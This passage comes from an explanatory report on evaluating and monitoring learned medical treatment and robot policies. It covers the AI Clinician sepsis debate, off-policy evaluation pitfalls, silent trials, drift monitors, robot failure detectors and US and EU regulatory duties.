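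The mortality finding is weak evidence. Months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's five developers, had plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. For their learned policy, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the same was true of a random policy and of one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels that the policies could recommend were close to zero. All three policies would therefore seem to agree with the doctors mainly about patients who were likely to survive. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a version of the same test, relating disagreement with a policy to patients' outcomes by regression.

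Jeter and colleagues challenged the AI Clinician's estimated value. In most of the original study's 500 runs, giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that when a patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors but hardly against the AI Clinician if it would have treated the patient differently. They also rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients. In one example, their version recommended no treatment for hours while a patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg.

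Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the rebuilt system was a different model and that one patient proved little. They explained that the no-drug estimate used only patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician had not benefited from the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. It also avoided very rare treatments. In 513 of its 750 patient states, it recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen more than 5 per cent of the time. But they accepted that where two policies differ, "little inference can be drawn", and described the system as a proof of concept that was not ready for patients.

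The reply deals well with the single patient, but the estimate is still unreliable. A method that can rank giving no treatment above doctors' care for sepsis is a poor basis for claiming that some other policy beats the doctors. The estimate may also have rested on very little evidence. At a 5 per cent match rate, only one patient in 400 would still match after two consecutive decisions.

### More than 17,000 evaluations

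Luo and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the evaluation method. They compared ten sepsis policies on nine measures, in 13 patient groups, with three rewards and five training runs, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five of the policies were trained, one by copying doctors and four by reinforcement learning. The other five were simple rules, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum.

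One of the simple rules scored higher on a standard estimator than every trained policy and the doctors. On another estimator, giving everyone the maximum dose ranked second out of ten. The best method also changed with the reward. One reinforcement-learning method came first under one reward and another came first under a second, but under a third, the policy that copied doctors beat all four reinforcement-learning methods.

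Luo and colleagues therefore recommend including simple rules in every evaluation. If an obviously bad rule seems to outperform doctors, auditors should distrust the estimator. This check takes almost no effort, but an estimator that passes may still be wrong in subtler ways.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports one of those subtler errors in records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. A learned policy for anti-clotting drugs appeared to do slightly better than doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002, and the result passed a standard check for hidden confounding. But the reward depended on patients' disability after three months, which partly reflects the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee removed the part of the reward that was predictable from patients' condition on arrival, the estimated improvement fell by three quarters and was no longer distinguishable from chance.

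### Results for small groups

Average results can hide a policy that works badly for some patients, so auditors compare error rates across groups. To do this, they need to know which group each patient belongs to. Deleting race from the inputs does not replace this comparison, because models can infer race from redacted notes.

Small groups make the comparison unreliable. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which children with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model detected every obstructed kidney among the girls, with a published confidence interval of 100 to 100 per cent, but there were only six. Even if those six were independent cases, the model could be missing up to 39 per cent of obstructed kidneys in girls. Among children with swelling on both sides, there was only one obstructed kidney.

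Like a fairness penalty, group comparisons also miss unlisted groups and mistakes that affect everyone equally.

### Stress tests

A stress test makes the policy's inputs or surroundings harder. Robotics researchers do this by moving the target or the camera. An auditor of a dosing policy could lower a patient's recorded blood pressure step by step to see whether the recommended dose changes, or hide the previous dose to see whether the policy was merely repeating it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented tests on difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal, before a system influences care.

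Simulated patients allow a longer test, in which each dose affects the patient's next state. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies trained on fixed data this way. Such a test can expose compounding errors that a comparison with old records cannot, but only if real patients respond as the simulator assumes.

The number of tests limits what a clean result can prove. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

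$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An audit needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs. If one run fails, the total rises to about 47,000. Any update that might change the policy's behaviour restarts the count.

If each handover takes ten seconds, 30,000 runs take about 83 hours, which a laboratory could manage. In sepsis, a run is one patient's whole course of treatment, so the test would need almost eight times as many patients as Gottesman and colleagues had in their test set.

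The runs must also be independent. Thirty thousand handovers to the same ten volunteers provide little evidence of how an eleventh person will reach for the tool. The bound applies only to the tested conditions, so it no longer holds if the gripper wears down or the hospital changes its monitors. It also covers only the failures that testers recognise.

### Reviewing harmful actions

An auditor can look for dangerous actions without knowing the best one. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazardous choices in sepsis care. They then used intensive-care records to count how often doctors had made those choices.

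| Hazardous choice | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and a sign of low fluid volume | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

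A policy that copied these doctors perfectly would leave more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure untreated, yet it would get a perfect score on a test of agreement with them. Some of the doctors' choices may have been right, however. The untreated patients tended to be less ill by other measures, and the record may leave out the doctor's reason. A reviewer therefore needs to check whether a flagged action was a mistake.

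The AI Clinician made 20,079 hazardous choices, compared with the doctors' 21,489. This partly answers Jeter and colleagues' worry about untreated low blood pressure. After Festor and colleagues retrained the system with a penalty for the four hazards, it made 18,929. But they measured the improvement on the same hazards they had penalised, so the drop does not show that the system became safer in other ways. Three of the six researchers had helped to develop the AI Clinician, so this was not an outside review.

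A second judge can look for faults that nobody listed in advance. In *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift*, a physiotherapist reviewed 72 cases from a system that plans stroke rehabilitation, choosing an action for each before seeing the system's recommendation so that it could not influence the choice. With only one judge, however, an audit cannot distinguish personal habit from good practice. A panel helps with this. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used one to confirm that certain sepsis recommendations were unsafe, but it acknowledges the objection that sepsis treatment has no ground truth. A panel may also make the same mistakes as the doctors whose decisions were recorded.

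### Recommending without acting

In a silent trial, the policy makes recommendations from live data, but the people providing care don't see them. This can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. Kwong and colleagues' kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out data. In its first silent trial the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, because the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

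The researchers first suspected that differences between the patients were the cause, since the new patients were younger and had more obstructed kidneys on the right side. Adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The model had learned from processed JPEGs, but the new images were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After the researchers added the new cases to the training data, the AUC exceeded 0.90 in a second silent trial. Further tests on the original data could not have revealed this fault, because all of those images had the same format.

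A silent trial of a dosing policy would also show whether laboratory results arrive in time. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring how often a model is applied to patients whom its training data do not cover. A hospital could use this rate to estimate how often the policy would recommend doses with little basis in its training data.

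The selective outcomes problem remains, however, because patients still receive only the doses the doctors choose. Compounding error can't appear either, because the policy's doses are never given and it never has to deal with their effects. A larger trial would not change this. The same limit applies to a robot policy that makes predictions while a person steers the arm. A silent trial also can't show whether doctors would follow bad advice.

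Many silent trials check less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 studies and found that most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was clinically true. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that there are no formal guidelines for these trials.

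Even a careful check can depend on the experts' own decisions. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if medical records showed that the child eventually needed surgery. If surgeons operated too readily, a model that had learned the same habit would have passed the check.

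## What can monitoring in deployment catch?

Drift monitoring continuously compares a deployed policy's inputs, actions or outcomes with those of a reference period. It can catch changes, but not a fault present from the start. A robot's failure detector can raise an alarm within about a second, while a hospital may need years of data to notice a small rise in complications.

### Inputs, actions and outcomes

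For a sepsis dosing policy, an input monitor compares recent patients with those in a reference period, such as the three months before launch. It reduces each patient's measurements to a short list of numbers and calculates a distance between the two groups. Some distance will arise by chance, so the monitor shuffles the patients between the groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one. The test does not use patient outcomes, so the only delay is the time needed to collect enough patients. A monthly test at this threshold would raise a false alarm about once every 20 months.

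An action monitor compares the doses the policy recommends in different periods. If nobody has altered the policy, a change in its doses must come from its inputs, and the monitor raises no alarm over input changes that don't affect the doses. Suppose a new machine reports blood pressure slightly too low, and the share of top vasopressor doses rises from 5 to 8 per cent. Detecting that rise reliably takes just over 1,000 decisions in each period. Those could come from about 50 patients, or somewhat more in practice, because decisions about the same patient are related. Developers can also monitor uncertainty by training several policies on the same data and raising an alarm when they disagree more often than before.

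An outcome monitor compares rates of harm, which matter most but take longest to measure. If adverse events rise from a rate of $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of patients needed in each period is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, $n$ is about 3,800. A unit that treats 100 such patients a month would need 38 months of new data, and about 38 additional patients would be harmed in that time. If the unit knew its old rate precisely from many years of records, it would still need about 1,750 new patients. Detecting a jump from 2 to 6 per cent takes only about 370 patients in each period.

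Checking the figures every week would catch a large jump sooner. But each check is another chance of a false alarm, so the unit would have to set a stricter threshold.

### A pandemic in the X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. They monitored a network that labels images for 14 conditions and does not choose treatments, but the same monitors could run on a dosing policy. They repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones.

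When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, radiologists could easily see that the X-rays had changed, but the network's average accuracy hardly changed. A monitor that combined the images with the network's outputs raised an alarm, but late. The stable accuracy did not prove that the network was safe, because COVID-19 was not among the 14 conditions and a network can label an unfamiliar disease as normal.

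Kore and colleagues then made artificial changes to samples of 4,000 images. The combined monitor raised an alarm when they added 5 per cent more patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took an increase of 30 per cent. They could not explain the difference, and warn that a monitor may protect some groups of patients less well than others. Sample size also mattered. With 4,000 images, the monitor raised an alarm when they increased the share of men by 40 per cent, but with 500 images it never did. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

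A monitor can raise an alarm when nothing harmful has happened. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal signals of two X-ray networks in ways that left every output the same. A monitor of those signals raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers changed the images instead, for example by blurring them, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases and the output monitor in 52 per cent. Output signals best predicted a rise in one measure of error, while internal signals best predicted losses on two other measures.

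Some alarms do coincide with real drops in accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports that its model became less accurate after sudden changes in X-ray manufacturer, patient age or hospital department, and that its monitor detected these changes. After an alarm, it is therefore sensible to check a sample of recent cases by hand before deciding whether to switch the system off.

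### Faults that raise no alarm

Suppose a policy has learned from doctors to give one group of patients pain relief less often than another. If the gap is the same size in the reference period and a year later, comparing the two periods shows no change, and more data wouldn't reveal the gap. If developers then retrained the policy to treat both groups equally, the monitor might raise an alarm because the gap had closed. To find the gap, someone has to compare the groups with each other or with a clinical guideline, as in an audit before deployment.

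The right action can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new trial shows that a different drug would cut complications from 2 to 1 per cent. The patients look the same, the policy keeps recommending the old drug, and complications stay at 2 per cent. The policy now causes avoidable harm, but none of the three monitors raises an alert, so someone has to read the trial and update the policy.

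Harm to a small group is hard to see in the overall average. If complications rise from 2 to 3 per cent in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the overall rate rises only from 2 to 2.1 per cent. Detecting that overall rise would take about 315,000 patients in each period. Monitoring the group separately would take 3,800 of its members, or about 38,000 patients overall. A hospital that monitored 20 groups this way would also expect about one false alarm in every round of tests.

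A monitor that compares each month with a recent one can miss slow drift. If the share of patients over 65 rises by one percentage point a month, each comparison shows almost no change, but after three years the share has risen by 36 points. Comparing each month with a fixed reference period would reveal the rise, but it would also set off alarms about seasonal illness and other harmless changes, so hospitals may need both comparisons.

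Outcomes are harder still to interpret because treatment affects them. If the policy causes more complications while a new antibiotic prevents the same number, the complication rate doesn't change. If doctors correct the policy's bad doses before patients receive them, outcomes stay good despite its mistakes. The number of corrections is then a better signal, and it is available immediately. A hospital could separate the policy's effect from other changes by introducing it in randomly chosen wards first.

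Treatment records also become less useful as a standard for judging a policy. In the insulin trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors accepted nearly all the system's advice. If a hospital retrained a policy on records like these, the "expert" doses would mostly be the system's own. The policy would appear to agree almost perfectly with the experts even if its advice were poor.

### How a robot's failure detector sets its threshold

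A run-time failure detector calculates a score at each moment while a robot works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns its score from successful runs alone. A high score means the robot's situation looks unlike those in the successful runs.

FAIL-Detect and many later detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which requires a set of successful calibration runs. In the simplest version, developers take the highest score from each of $N$ runs, sort these peaks from lowest to highest, and use the one in position

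$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With 19 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, this is position 19, the highest peak of all. If a new successful run is of the same kind as the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of setting off a false alarm. FAIL-Detect's threshold also varies over the course of a run, because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others.

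*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that this kind of calibration guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average over many possible calibration sets, and does not guarantee that a detector will catch failures. With 19 runs in each set, one set in 20 would give a true false-alarm rate above about 15 per cent. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. A detector calibrated this way also accepts whatever the successful runs contained, so an arm that passed too close to people in those runs can do so again without an alarm.

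Xu and colleagues measured FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50 per cent. FAIL-Detect reached about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots, but these averages use whichever score worked best in each test. When the researchers gave the real robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, most versions of the detector performed worse with the old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every run. Recalibrating the thresholds can help, but it requires successful runs in the new conditions.

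### Detectors for general-purpose robots

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models. A small network is trained on the model's internal signals from both successful and failed runs. Its AUC was about 0.78 on simulated tasks it had not trained on, and it adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the part before anything went wrong. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue that this makes the timing of its alarms inaccurate, and show one alarm that came too early and one that came too late. They ask people to mark when the failure began, but only in the runs where the detector is least certain.

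Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train their detector on the moments before a failure and leave out what follows. They then measure the share of failures it catches by the time the failure begins, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. The detector caught 48 to 75 per cent of failures on familiar tasks, depending on the setting, and 26 to 48 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The lowest figure came from the real robot, where a version of SAFE did almost as well.

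The main advance is in calibration. The method sets limits on both false alarms and missed early warnings, and does not certify a threshold if the data cannot support those limits. It certified no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the limits. On familiar tasks, the limits held in every certified test. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of certified tests, compared with at most 21 per cent for older methods. This is a large improvement, but the guarantee is still weak on unfamiliar tasks because it can fail in more than half of the certified tests.

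In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. On one real robot, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. But a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73, because failures were common in that test.

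*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a method intended to reduce false alarms. It passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards harmless ones such as a minor change in the scene.

The best detection rate comes from surgical robots. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a model to judge whether the camera image matches what successful runs would produce after the same commands. They tested it on four tasks, two simulated and two with a real robot and synthetic tissue. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6 per cent of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. The alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay averaged less than a tenth of a second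 when simulated blood covered the camera, but 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position.

The researchers deliberately caused most of the failures, for example by opening the gripper. The detector was less reliable on failures the policy produced on its own, and much less reliable with a fixed camera.

| Camera | Policy's own failures caught | Deliberate failures caught |
|---|---|---|
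| On the wrist | 87.8% | 98.7% |
| Fixed | 20.0% | 56.5% |

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

A correct alarm can still come too late. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues tested this by returning simulated robots to saved moments in a run and having them try again. Of 66 failed runs in one test, only 14 contained any moment from which the policy would probably have succeeded if left to continue. In those 14, the last such moment typically came at step 44 of 220. One simple detector, which counts steps without progress, caught 88 per cent of all the failures, but on average it raised the alarm at step 133.

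False alarms also have a cost if the robot stops and starts again each time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still worthwhile:

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta+C}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures caught, $c$ the cost of one time step, and $T_f-t_d$ the number of steps saved by stopping early. $\Delta$ is the cost of an unnecessary reset, less any time it saves, and $C$ is the expected cost of completing the task after starting again. For the progress detector, $f^*$ was 1 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent. A detector modelled on SAFE was set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent but reached 26.5 per cent on new data. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, $f^*$ would be only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent.

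These figures count only the time a failure wastes. In the simulations, every failure was a robot running out of time, and nobody could get hurt. If each failure also did damage as bad as one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the progress detector's break-even rate would rise to about 11 per cent, and its false alarms would be worth tolerating. If a robot works near people, a missed failure could do far more harm than that.

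### Handing control to a person

Human supervision adds another delay. Huang and colleagues measured how long the alarm took, but a surgeon would then have to look up, understand the problem and take control. If that takes two seconds, detection takes one, and an instrument is drifting at a centimetre a second, the instrument moves three centimetres before anyone corrects it. Slowing the robot down shortens that distance, which is one reason the gallbladder robot worked more slowly than a surgeon.

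Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore a detector. Podolinsky and colleagues give the formula for the chance that an alarm is real:

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

Here $f$ is the false-alarm rate. With the surgical detector's figures and a robot that fails in 1 per cent of runs, only 28 per cent of alarms would be real. If the robot failed in 0.1 per cent of runs, fewer than 4 per cent would be. A more reliable robot therefore needs a detector with a lower false-alarm rate, or its supervisor will mostly be dismissing false alarms.

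People may also defer to a machine that is usually right. The 98.9 per cent acceptance rate in the insulin trial does not show whether doctors checked each dose before accepting it. A hospital could test whether its own doctors check by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into training exercises and counting how many they reject.

Doctors may also lose practice. A doctor who used to make 1,000 dosing decisions a year, and now overrides 1.1 per cent of the machine's recommendations, does so only 11 times a year. If the policy hands over when it is uncertain, the cases left to the doctor will also tend to be the hardest. Regular shifts or simulator sessions without the policy could help doctors keep their skills.

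The fallback also needs a safe state to return to. A robot folding a shirt can freeze, but an arm holding tissue under tension may do damage whether it freezes or lets go. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a fixed recovery routine in which the robot paused, released its grip in some cases, backed away and let the policy try again. In the test with 66 failures, the number with at least one recoverable moment rose from 14 to 33. With a deliberately weakened policy, the same routine reduced the number from 50 to 43 out of 51. Developers therefore have to test the fallback as carefully as the policy.

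A dosing policy can't stop safely in the middle of treatment the way a robot arm can freeze in place. If a vasopressor pump switches off, blood pressure may collapse within minutes. If the pump continues at the last dose, that dose may soon be wrong. The policy needs a simple backup rule that takes over when it stops, such as holding the dose within fixed limits, and a named clinician who can arrive before that rule becomes dangerous.

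### Duties in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has final guidance on updating AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers plans that describe future changes in advance. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), companies have to specify and validate the changes beforehand and then carry them out exactly as planned. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance is not binding, and that a change that follows the plan needs no new application if the device remains safe and effective. A policy that keeps learning from each day's patients would be hard to fit into such a plan, because nobody can describe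 its next version in advance.

The FDA's expectations on drift are less settled. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes separate guidance in which the FDA asks developers to monitor performance after launch and look for drift. The agency still lists the final version on the lower-priority part of its agenda. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the agency has also asked the public which measures and monitoring methods work in real clinical use.

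The EU's AI Act goes further, but most of its duties on monitoring and oversight do not apply yet. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their life. It also requires human oversight, including awareness of the tendency to over-rely on a machine and a way to stop the system safely. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force has moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the change. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, Cooley gives a new date of 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Meanwhile, EU medical-device law still requires manufacturers to watch for problems after a product goes on sale.

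Only parts of the AI Act will apply directly to robots that count as machinery, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The European Commission must write the remaining high-risk requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028.
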